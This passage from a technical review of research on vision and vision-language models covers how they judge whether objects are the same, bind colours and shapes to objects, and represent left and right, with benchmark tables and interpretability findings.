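| Curves | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

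After training only on curves, the model could judge almost perfectly whether two photographed objects were the same, but after training on photographs it performed at chance on curves. A model has to compare shapes to judge black curves, whereas it can judge photographs by colour or texture, which usually differ between two objects.

A further test supports this explanation. The experimenters showed the model pairs of objects that matched in colour and texture but differed in shape. The model classified 89% of these pairs as "same" after training on coloured shapes, but only 2% after training on the same shapes in plain grey. Networks can therefore favour colour and texture over shape when they compare objects, much as they do when they name them, and the choice of training pictures can largely remove this tendency.

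Both objects in these "same" pictures are identical pixel by pixel, so a model might be matching small patches instead of whole objects. Tartaglini and colleagues checked this with 1,024 computer-rendered scenes of objects on a table. The objects were rotated independently, and the lighting and camera angle altered their pixels further. The CLIP transformers still scored between 80% and 90% without training on such scenes. No other combination of architecture and pretraining, including CLIP's ResNet, transferred consistently.

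The result has limits. One of the five training runs on curves did substantially worse on the other sets, even though the runs differed only in their random starting conditions. None of the "different" pairs in the main tests differed by something as subtle as a reversed arrowhead. Infants under a year old need fewer than ten examples to learn sameness, whereas the model had 6,400 training pictures on top of its pretraining.

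Much of the ability to judge sameness came from pretraining. Tartaglini and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on CLIP's unchanged embeddings, and it judged sameness with 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the dataset. CLIP's single embedding of a whole image therefore retained information about whether the objects in it were the same.

CLIP's captions may have helped, since some contain phrases such as "two of", but they can't be essential. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) also obtained at least 97% accuracy on new test pictures with DINOv2, which was trained without captions. They suggest that the amount of pretraining data may matter more than the training method.

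### Objects first, comparison later

Lepori and colleagues also examined how the successful transformers reach their answers. They used simple pictures of two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. Each object filled its own patch or group of patches, so they could follow the information about each object through the network.

The CLIP model they examined has 12 layers. In the early layers, patches mostly exchanged information with other patches of the same object. Exchange between the two objects grew gradually and peaked at layer 6. Lepori and colleagues call the first half of the layers the perceptual stage and the second half the relational stage. In the perceptual stage, the transformer separates the objects on its own, somewhat as Kim and colleagues did by hand when they gave each object its own channel. The task is easier here, though, because the objects never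 share a patch.

Attention patterns show only where information could flow, so the experimenters also changed the network's internal values. In the early layers, they found that one part of an object's vectors encodes colour and another encodes shape. In a picture whose two objects differed only in colour, they replaced the colour part of one object's vectors with one from another picture that matched the other object's colour. The network's answer changed from "different" to "same". From layer 5 on, such replacements no longer reliably changed the answer, which suggests that the comparison had already begun.

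If the network's comparison were completely general, it would treat any two equal vectors as the same colour, even if they corresponded to no real colour. Lepori and colleagues tested this by giving both objects the same invented vector. The network's answer usually changed to "same" when the vector was the sum of two familiar ones, and less often when it was a blend of them. Vectors of random numbers had no such effect. The network had learned more than a list of objects, but its comparison still depended on familiar kinds of colour and shape.

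They also gave the network a harder task with four objects in two pairs. It had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation, which they did if both matched or neither did. In the CLIP model, information passed first within objects, then between the members of a pair, and finally between the pairs. At layer 5, adding a single direction to a pair's vectors made the network treat a "same" pair as "different", whatever the objects looked like.

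Transformers without pretraining did not develop the two stages and did poorly. Lepori and colleagues gave them two kinds of extra guidance during training. One rewarded the network for encoding shape and colour separately, and the other rewarded it for attending within objects first and between them later.

| Extra guidance | Are two objects the same? | Do two pairs show the same relation? |
|---|---|---|
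| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Attention within objects, then between | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 94.1% |

Either kind was enough for the simple task, but comparing pairs required both. A network can therefore misjudge a relation because it encodes the objects badly or because it compares them badly, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which.

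### Choosing by relation or by resemblance

Relational match-to-sample, a test from research on children and animals, shows whether a participant who has to choose will match pictures by the objects in them or by the relation between those objects. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues adapted it for vision-language models in *Matching Object or Relation?* (October 2026). The relations in their version are patterns of size and colour, which build on sameness. In small-large-small, for instance, the first and third objects are the same size and the middle one differs.

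In each trial, the model sees two sample pictures that share a nonsense name such as "XXX". One sample might show three blue circles and the other three red triangles, both in the pattern small-large-small. The model must then decide which of two further pictures is also an XXX:

- The relational match shows new objects, such as green squares, in the pattern small-large-small.
- The object match reuses a blue circle and red triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern.

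Nobody has said what XXX means, so neither choice is wrong and the test measures preference rather than accuracy. Young children and apes tend to choose the object match, and people shift towards the relational match as they grow up. Minegishi and colleagues ran 729 trials per model with the two candidates in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%.

The percentages below show how often each model chose the relational match, first when it had to answer directly and then when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

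| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |

The largest commercial models chose the relation almost every time. When GPT-5.4-mini answered directly, it chose the relation in 32.2% of trials and the object match in about two thirds, a consistent preference rather than guessing. It mostly chose the relation when it reasoned step by step, so its low score on direct answers doesn't mean it couldn't detect the relation; often it could. The smallest Qwen model chose the relation 50% of the time with or without step-by-step reasoning, showing no preference.

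The strength of the pattern also affects the choice. In a separate set of trials, GPT-5.4-mini chose the relation about 23% of the time with three objects per picture and about 67% with twenty. Random variation in the objects' colours and sizes made the models tested choose the relation less often.

A model could still score 100% by using a simpler strategy. In the original trials, for example, only the object match mixed shapes, so a model could have picked the picture with uniform shapes. Minegishi and colleagues removed this clue and retested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their rates changed by more than two percentage points.

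They also tested numerical equality. For example, the samples might be three red squares and three blue triangles, which share only their number, and the candidates three green circles and five red squares. Answering directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the candidate with the equal number 99.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.0% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 fell from 99.7% on the size and colour patterns to 57.0%, so a strong preference for one relation doesn't guarantee an equally strong preference for another.

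To see how the choice arises, Minegishi and colleagues compared the vectors of the four pictures at every layer of the open models. In the early layers of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the samples were most similar to the picture that reused their objects. About 30% of the way through the network, they became more similar to the picture with the same pattern. This change came later in the 4-billion-parameter version and never happened in the smallest one.

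Minegishi and colleagues describe this as two competing circuits, one organised by objects and the other by relations. By "circuit" they mean layers and components that measurably affect the choice, not a complete wiring diagram. The order of the circuits resembles that of the perceptual and relational stages that Lepori and colleagues found. In Lepori's study, however, the early stage supplied the objects that the later stage compared, while Minegishi's two circuits push the model towards different answers.

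The relational circuit relies on a small number of attention heads, the units in an attention layer that each compute their own weights between vectors. In the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, switching off the three most influential relational heads reduced relational choices from 100% to 50% when the model answered directly. It also lowered performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, by more than switching off three random heads did. But when the altered model reasoned step by step in the matching test, it again chose the relation every time. Written reasoning must therefore use a mechanism that doesn't need those heads, which the experiments do not identify.

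## Keeping track of which feature belongs to which object

Before a network can compare two objects, it has to represent which features belong to each. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle, so a list of features cannot distinguish the two pictures. Researchers call this pairing of features with objects "binding". The binding problem is how a brain or a network can do this for several objects at once without mixing up their features.

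### Adding features or multiplying them

A small example shows how the pairing can disappear. Let a code have four entries, for red, blue, square and circle. An object gets a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others, and the code for a scene is the sum of the codes for its objects:

- red square + blue circle = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- blue square + red circle = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

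Both scenes have the same code, so every later layer responds to them identically. Longer vectors would not help, because the code is a sum, and a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are grouped.

A conjunctive code avoids this by having an entry for every combination of features. It multiplies each colour entry of an object by each of its shape entries, an operation called the outer product, and then adds up the results for all the objects:

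| Entry | Red square and blue circle | Blue square and red circle |
|---|---|---|
| red × square | 1 | 0 |
| red × circle | 0 | 1 |
| blue × square | 0 | 1 |
| blue × circle | 1 | 0 |

The conjunctive code distinguishes the scenes, but it is larger. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 entries in the additive code and 64 in the conjunctive one. Adding eight textures and eight sizes raises these numbers to 32 and 4,096.

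The conjunctive code also makes it harder to generalise. Suppose a network learns from red squares and red circles that red objects are hot. With the additive code, it can store this as a weight on the "red" entry, which also applies to a red triangle. The conjunctive code gives a red triangle its own entry, which was 0 in every training picture, so training never adjusted its weight. Researchers call a code compositional if it reuses the same features for different objects, as the additive code does.

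A network can represent each object as the sum of its feature vectors without confusion, as long as each object has its own vector. When the network adds the vectors of different objects together, as it does in pooling, it can lose track of which feature belongs to which object.

### How much of the pairing image networks keep

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of the pairing survives. Their pictures each contained 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, out of eight possible colours and eight possible shapes. A feature code F records which colours and shapes occur in a picture, and an object code O records which of the 64 possible combinations occur. If Z is a network's representation of the picture, its binding information is

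I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone examines Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the test pictures, H(O) was 39.9 bits. Knowing all the colours and shapes removes only 7.0 bits, which leaves roughly 8 billion possible sets of objects.

Huang and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to work out the object code from the vectors of DINOv2:

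| Input to the probe | Type of probe | Binding information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | linear | 14.3% |
| Class token | quadratic (multiplies pairs of entries) | 44.9% |
| Class token | four-layer network | 48.5% |
| All patch vectors | attention, then quadratic | 92.2% |

The patch vectors kept nearly all of the pairing, while the class token, which summarises the whole image, kept about half. The linear probe recovered almost nothing beyond the list of features. The quadratic probe did nearly as well as a network with about 46 times as many parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that the class token encodes objects largely through products of colour and shape, much like the outer product above. A better probe might recover more, so the percentages are minimum estimates. They also measure only what a probe can decode, which may be more than the network uses.

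Pooling lost far more in a test with small objects and heavy clutter. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) placed one small target among 10 to 50 other objects, some with its colour and some with its shape. They trained probes on the unchanged image network SigLIP to name the target's colour and shape. A probe scored only if it was right about both the original picture and a version in which the target had swapped features with another object, which left the overall list of colours and shapes unchanged.

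A probe that received the average of all patch vectors succeeded for 3.5% of the pairs, just above the 2.8% expected from guessing. A probe that first learned which patches to select succeeded for 93.5% of them. When the target was alone in the picture, both probes succeeded more than 99% of the time.

Averaging fails partly because it dilutes small objects. If a change to the target alters M of the N patch vectors, the average moves by only M/N times the mean change in those patches. SigLIP produced 729 patch vectors, and a target 14 pixels wide can overlap at most four patches, so M/N is at most about 0.5%. Dilution is separate from mixing up features and lowers accuracy on its own. In a version with only black shapes, where no colour could be paired with the wrong shape, averaging scored 58.9% and selection 93.7%, while guessing would score about 25%.

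### Errors in models that receive the patches

Vision-language models typically receive separate vectors for different parts of an image, so pooling into a single embedding cannot explain their mistakes. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues tested four leading models of the time (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on tasks that psychologists use to study binding.

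In the first task, visual search, the models had to decide whether a picture contained a certain object. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, all four models were always right, even with 50 other objects. A green L among red Ls and green Ts was harder to detect, because neither its colour nor its shape was unique. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew.

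The models counted up to about five objects well but did much worse with six or more. They were most accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, and least accurate when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the objects' representations. When the objects are identical, a model cannot match a colour to the wrong shape, so these errors must come from failing to represent the objects separately.

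The third task tested for mixed-up features more directly. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects, and the experimenters counted how many corrections each list needed. They also counted the feature triplets in each scene. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up these features might report a yellow X.

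The number of triplets can vary widely while the number of objects stays fixed. A scene of twelve objects contains no triplets if every object is a different colour, but 72 if the objects cover every combination of three colours and four shapes, because each object then shares its colour with three others and its shape with two. The models made more errors as the number of triplets rose, and also as the number of objects rose. Image generators such as DALL-E 3 showed a similar pattern when drawing scenes from written descriptions.

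Separating the objects reduced the errors. In an analogy task with three pairs of objects, GPT-4V listed all the features correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs shared one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own. Its accuracy in naming the relation within a pair rose from 80% to 91%. Binding errors do not explain every failure, since Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed all the features correctly in both conditions but solved only 56% of the analogies with one image and 60% with three.

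### Why similar objects interfere

A vision-language model has to retrieve the right features from among many patch vectors. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, examined how Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, does this when it completes a description of a picture. Attention heads around layers 18 to 21 compute the position of the object to be described next. Heads in the following layers use this position to retrieve the object's colour and shape from the corresponding patches. When the researchers swapped the position signals of two objects, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. The model therefore uses location to keep track of which features belong to the same object, and Assouel and colleagues traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

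The mechanism must work even when objects' vectors overlap. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, used pictures of single objects to derive a vector for each of 36 combinations of colour and shape in versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. In all three models, the vectors of two objects with the same colour or shape were more similar than those of objects that shared neither, as they would be if each vector were the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

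In pictures with up to 40 objects, accuracy fell as the vector of the most similar other object came closer to the target's. The correlations between similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. When the vectors were very similar, the models missed targets and also reported absent ones. Savietto and colleagues grouped trials by similarity before computing the correlations, so the figures overstate how well similarity predicts any single answer.

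In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that the similarities inside Qwen2.5-VL had a correlation of 0.93 with those expected from a compositional code and 0.63 with those expected from a conjunctive one. During a search, the model's attention went mainly to wrong objects that shared a feature with the target. For example, a search for a green T would also direct attention to green Ls and red Ts.

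Binding errors are therefore partly a side effect of shared features, which let a model apply what it knows about a colour to a shape it has never seen in that colour. Campbell and colleagues argue that the errors are evidence that a model has learned such reusable features, because a purely conjunctive code would give the green L and the green T unrelated representations. That code would prevent the interference, but what the model learned about green Ts would not carry over to green Ls.

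### People need time to bind

People face the same problem. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) summarises Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, in which attention selects one location at a time and combines the features there. Without this step, people can experience illusory conjunctions, in which a feature of one object appears to belong to another. Someone who has to answer quickly, or whose attention is overloaded, may report a red square after viewing a green square and a red circle.

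People avoid most of these errors if they have time to examine the objects one by one. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave the same search pictures to 1,250 people and to three lightweight models, Gemma 3 and two versions of Gemini Flash-Lite. The target was a yellow square or cube among up to 255 other objects. When its colour was unique, extra objects made little difference to people or models. When only its combination of features was unique, people became slower and less accurate as objects were added, and the models' error rates reached 40% to 50% in the hardest conditions. Across 18 conditions, the rank correlation between human and model error rates was 0.82.

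The errors were less alike. People took longer when the target was absent but usually answered correctly. The models were often biased towards one answer. In the most crowded pictures of yellow circles and blue squares, they were wrong at most 9% of the time when there was a yellow square, but more than half the time when there was none. Some of these false reports may be illusory conjunctions, but a bias towards answering "present" would also produce them. In other conditions, the models were biased towards "absent" instead. The correlation therefore shows that the same pictures are difficult for people and models, but not that both fail for the same reason.

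### Handling objects one at a time

If interference comes from processing many objects at once, a model should do better when it processes a few at a time. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, tested this without retraining. They drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the resulting rows and told the model to scan them in order. The table gives the results for flat synthetic pictures before and after. The search score combines accuracy on pictures with and without the target, so a model that always answers "no" gets 0.

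| Model | Search score | Counting accuracy | Errors per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 12.0% → 38.8% | 1.94 → 1.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 → 0.66 | 8.5% → 10.7% | 3.01 → 2.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 6.3% → 19.1% | 3.65 → 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 5.8% → 40.8% | 8.12 → 7.39 |

The lines helped in most cases, though they made Llama 4's descriptions worse. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step without the lines helped less. The row numbers mattered mainly for counting. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o's counting accuracy was 16.9% without lines, 19.1% with unnumbered rows and 31.6% with numbered rows, while its search score was nearly as high with unnumbered rows as with numbered ones. Numbered rows may help a model keep track of which objects it has already counted. The gains in counting were small on photographs, and Qwen2.5-VL did slightly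 worse than it had without the lines.

Pointing takes the idea further by making the model write down the coordinates of each object in turn. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo, an open model trained to do this. As it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the corresponding object, most clearly in layer 19. They then replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for a later object in the sequence. Molmo continued from the later object and skipped those in between, which shows that its attention controls the search.

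To test whether pointing prevents binding errors, researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search pictures with 50 objects each. One version answered immediately, while the other first listed the objects with their coordinates, shapes and colours. Both were almost perfect on new pictures of this kind, even when the target was a combination of colour and shape that had never been the target in training. The training pictures had contained at most one target each. When the researchers added more copies of the target, which should make the search easier, only the pointing version remained accurate.

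The two versions also differed in counting. After training on pictures with up to ten objects, the pointing version could count 11 to 15 objects, but the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%. The direct version had apparently learned regularities of the training pictures instead of a general way to count. This fits an earlier warning by Campbell and colleagues that ordinary training on such tasks might remove binding errors but worsen generalisation.

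Models that wrote dots in place of the coordinates did worse, so longer answers alone do not explain why pointing helped. The best results came from giving an object's coordinates immediately before its description. However, both versions struggled to count objects in photographs, even within the range of numbers they had trained on. The training also required a written list of coordinates for every picture, which Haputhanthri and colleagues consider impractical for a broad range of tasks.

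### Search in the models of 2026

The strongest models of 2026 no longer fail the basic search task. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini 54%, which is about chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both reached 98%, roughly as accurate as people with unlimited time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% when it answered directly and 98% when it could reason first.

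GPT-5.5's reasoning grew longer with the number of letters, as human search time does, but the resemblance is only partial. When the target was present, each additional letter added about five tokens to the model's reasoning and about 9 milliseconds to people's search time. When the target was absent, each letter added about 26 milliseconds for people but only about three tokens for GPT-5.5. The model may stop early when it finds nothing.

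Claude Opus 4.8 was equally accurate using a median of only about five tokens per picture. Some current models can therefore bind colour and shape in crowded pictures without a written search, though Wick could not examine what happens inside them. Wick also tested counting, but only with one to four Ts among other letters. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the exact number in 96.7% of pictures and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%. These results do not show how well either model would count 20 objects, which the models of 2024 failed to do correctly.

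## Left, right, above and below in models that match images to text

To judge which of two objects is on the left, a model has to pair each object with a position and then compare the positions, whereas a search for a red T tests whether it can pair a colour with a shape. In CLIP and other contrastive image-text models, information about which object is where can be lost when the network pools its patches into one embedding, or it can remain in the embedding in a form that does not match the embeddings of captions. Vision-language models rarely reduce a whole picture to one embedding, but they can still confuse the two objects in a question or favour the wrong answer word.

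### Why matching captions rarely requires word order

CLIP trains on batches of N images and their N captions. It computes an embedding for each image and caption, then the similarity S_jk between every image j and every caption k, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The loss for image j is

−log [ exp(a·S_jj) / (exp(a·S_j1) + … + exp(a·S_jN)) ]

where a is a learned scale factor. The loss is small when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second loss does the same for each caption across the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

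Suppose one caption in the batch is "a cup to the left of a bowl" and the others describe a dog on a sofa and boats in a harbour. The words "cup" and "bowl" are enough to match the first caption to its image, so the loss for that image can approach zero even if the text network ignores word order and the image network ignores layout. Arrangement matters only if the batch also contains "a bowl to the left of a cup". A model that ignored arrangement would then give both captions the same probability, at most 1/2, and the loss for the image could not fall below −log(1/2), or about 0.69. Ordinary collections of captioned images contain few such pairs.

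Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how much word order helps models match images to captions. They shuffled all the words in the captions of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. BLIP, another image-text model of the time, ranked a correct caption first for 81.4% of the 5,000 test photographs before the shuffling and 69.0% after it. CLIP dropped from 50.3% to 34.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such losses marginal, but that is hard to accept for CLIP, which lost about a third of its correct answers. Even so, CLIP could often find the right caption among thousands with their words shuffled.

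### Tests that use the same words twice

Matching tests of this kind could not reveal whether a model ignored arrangement, so researchers wrote pairs of captions that differ only in word order. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 examples, each with two images and two captions made of the same words. In one example, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the second describes a shopping cart in a tree. A model scores every combination of image and caption. It passes the caption test if the right caption scores higher for both images, and the image test if the right image scores higher for both captions.

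| | Caption test | Image test | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

CLIP scored below chance on the image test because it often gave the same image the higher score for both captions, which counts as a failure. The best of the other models passed both tests on 14.5% of the examples.

Winoground also tests abilities other than judging relations. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), an earlier analysis found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. Some depend on fine points of interpretation, such as who has the magnifying glass in "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass". People passed both tests on only 41.2% of these examples.

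Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger and narrower test called ARO. One part has 23,937 cases in which a model chooses between two captions for a photograph, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose correctly in 49% of the left/right cases, where guessing would give 50%.

They then trained CLIP further on batches that included a swapped version of each caption as a wrong answer, and called the result NegCLIP. Its accuracy on the relation test, averaged over the different relations, rose from 63% to 81%. The results for single relations are much less even:

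| Relation | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47% | 99% |
| on | 52% | 86% |
| behind | 56% | 29% |
| to the left of | 49% | 50% |
| to the right of | 49% | 50% |

A model can often reject "the shirt is wearing the man" without the photograph, because the sentence is absurd. "The cup is to the left of the bowl" and its reverse are equally plausible, and the extra training made no difference on such pairs. This suggests that NegCLIP learned more about which sentences are likely than about how objects are arranged. It also fits a wider objection raised by Udandarao and colleagues in 2025, that a model can often pass such tests without using the image. The objection does not apply to Winoground, where a model that prefers the same caption for both images fails the caption test.

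Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, introduced What's Up, a test that uses photographs of pairs of objects, with each pair shown in different arrangements. The part most relevant here shows one object on, under, or to the left or right of the other. The background and viewpoint stay the same, so a model cannot work out the relation from the objects or the scene. This part has 412 photographs, 206 of which show left or right. Kamath and colleagues acknowledged that the test is small.

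### Left and right in the embedding, out of reach of captions

A score near 50% does not show where the relation was lost. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) separated two possible causes in ten contrastive models, including several versions of CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2. In an access failure, the pooled embedding contains the relation, but comparing that embedding with a caption's does not recover the relation. In a pooling failure, the relation is present in the patches but missing from the pooled embedding.

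They distinguished the two by using mirror images, which contain the same objects with left and right exchanged. Let z(I) be the pooled embedding of image I, and let FI be its mirror image. The embedding is the sum of two parts:

- z⁺ = (z(I) + z(FI)) / 2, which is the same for the image and its mirror image
- z⁻ = (z(I) − z(FI)) / 2, which changes sign when the image is mirrored

For example, if z(I) = (0.8, 0.3) and z(FI) = (0.8, 0.1), then z⁺ = (0.8, 0.2) and z⁻ = (0, 0.1). For the mirror image, z⁻ is (0, −0.1). A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. If w is its list of weights, then

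w·z(I) − w·z(FI) = 2 w·z⁻(I)

so the probe can only tell an image from its mirror image through z⁻. In the ten models, this part is tiny. Its length is about 0.05, while the whole embedding has length 1.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained linear probes to tell left from right in the What's Up photographs and tested them on new pairs of objects. They also tested the models' own scoring by giving each model a caption, a photograph and its mirror image, and recording which image scored higher. Some models favor one version of a picture regardless of the caption. The largest SigLIP 2 model, for instance, scored the original photograph higher 35.0% of the time with the correct caption and exactly as often with the opposite one. The last column below corrects for this bias. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

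| Model | Probe on whole embedding | Probe on z⁻ | Model's own scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.4% | 77.1% | 51.0% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 91.3% | 47.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 93.7% | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 65.0% | 93.7% | 50.0% |

The embeddings distinguish left from right in these photographs, but the models' own scoring does not use this difference. Removing z⁺ makes the difference easier to detect.

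A caption can pick out the correct photograph only if the difference between the embeddings of "left" and "right" captions points in roughly the same direction as the difference between those of left and right photographs. The models fail because these two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that never exceeded 0.079 in absolute value. The text networks also give "left" and "right" almost the same embedding, with cosines between 0.972 and 0.996.

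Rewording the captions hardly helps. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions per model, chose the pair of captions that worked best on half of the object pairs, and tested it on the other half. Nine models stayed near chance. For the ConvNeXt version of CLIP, the search found a pair of captions that was right about 68% of the time, but the wording was bizarre, beginning "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side".

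These results hold for clean photographs of two objects. On VSR, a set of more cluttered everyday photographs, the probe on the pooled embedding scored only 47.5% to 52.7%.

### When pooling removes the order

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found a clear pooling failure in pictures that differ only in the relation between two objects. They pasted cut-outs of both objects onto a plain background and rotated the arrangement in 90-degree steps, keeping each object upright. A cup that starts to the right of a bowl moves below it, then to its left, then above it. They made 300 such sets of four pictures.

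Probes of the pooled embeddings detected whether the objects were side by side or one above the other with 99.8% to 100% accuracy. They identified which object was on the left with only 46.3% to 58.7% accuracy. Probes that classified all four arrangements scored 47.5% to 50.8%, about what knowing the axis and guessing the order would give. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better, apart from a slight effect in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The same probes easily recovered an artificial signal of equal strength, so the information about order was probably missing from the embeddings and not merely hard to decode. The patch features still contained it, and a simple calculation on them identified the right arrangement in 81.1% to 98.6% of cases.

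The cup and the bowl occupy the same two places whether the cup is on the left or the right, so a network has to encode which object is in which place. This is a form of the binding problem. The What's Up photographs may be easier because moving one object also changes which side of the other is empty, and an embedding could keep that difference without encoding which object is where. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou did not test this, and they did not establish why pooling discards the order.

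### Recomputing the relation from the patches

Since the patches contain the relation in both cases, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou repaired the models without retraining them. Each patch j has a feature vector p_j and a horizontal coordinate x_j, which runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The repair stores one extra vector for each image:

X = (x₁p₁ + x₂p₂ + … + x_Np_N) / N

Let t(cup) be the text embedding of "a photo of a cup". The product X·t(cup) is negative if the patches that resemble a cup are mostly on the left. For the query "cup left of bowl", the repaired model adds a multiple of X·t(bowl) − X·t(cup) to its usual score. If the cup matches one patch at −0.5 and the bowl matches one at 0.5, each with strength 1, this difference is 1/N. If the objects swap places, it becomes −1/N. The model uses a similar vector for above and below. The word "left" now only determines the sign,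 so the text network does not need to represent it well.

They tested the repair on searches through 118,287 COCO photographs. Each query had a correct photograph and up to 20 distractors with the same kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Test | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right: correct photo beats a reversed one | 50% | 51.7% | 87.4% |
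| Left/right: correct photo ranks first of 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 50.7% |
| Above/below: correct photo beats a reversed one | 50% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| Above/below: correct photo ranks first of 21 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 41.1% |

In these tests, the repaired models received the two objects and the relation as separate items. When a program had to extract them from ordinary sentences, it succeeded for only 37% of the left/right queries, and the average in the first row fell to 62.8%. The repair also made matching worse for captions that contained a relation. On COCO, the share of these captions that ranked the correct image first fell from 29–53%, depending on the model, to 19–30%. The extra vectors triple the storage per image, or double it with compression. The method does not cover depth relations such as "in front of".

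### How training can produce left and right

Retraining did not solve the problem when Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried it. They trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 natural images and varied the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation, up to 100%. When the models used their own scoring on What's Up, their average left/right accuracy was 50.0%, and more relational captions did not improve it.

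They also trained models on batches that contained the exact left/right counterpart of each example. The contrastive loss should then reward a model for representing how objects are arranged, yet these models scored between 47.1% and 52.9%. A shortage of reversed examples therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least at this scale. These runs used 65,536 image-text pairs, whereas the original CLIP trained on 400 million.

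Models trained with the same objective do learn left and right when the pictures are much simpler. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) used images made of a single row of ten pixels. Each object was one pixel, with a number for its kind, and the captions had the form "17 is on the left of 19". They trained small transformers on pairs drawn from some kinds of object, then tested them on pairs of kinds that had never appeared together in training.

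Accuracy on the new pairs rose with the number of kinds of object in training, but the variety of positions mattered little. The training data contained both orders of every pair. With 15 kinds of object and ten images per ordered pair, a random batch of 50 would contain about five reversed pairs, so training would constantly penalize a model that ignored order.

To find out how the models did it, Yamamoto and colleagues reduced the image network to a single attention layer. A transformer's input vector at each position is the sum of a content vector e and a position vector p. The raw attention that the class token c pays to an object o therefore splits into four terms, where W is a learned matrix:

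(e_c + p_c) W (e_o + p_o) = e_c W e_o + e_c W p_o + p_c W e_o + p_c W p_o

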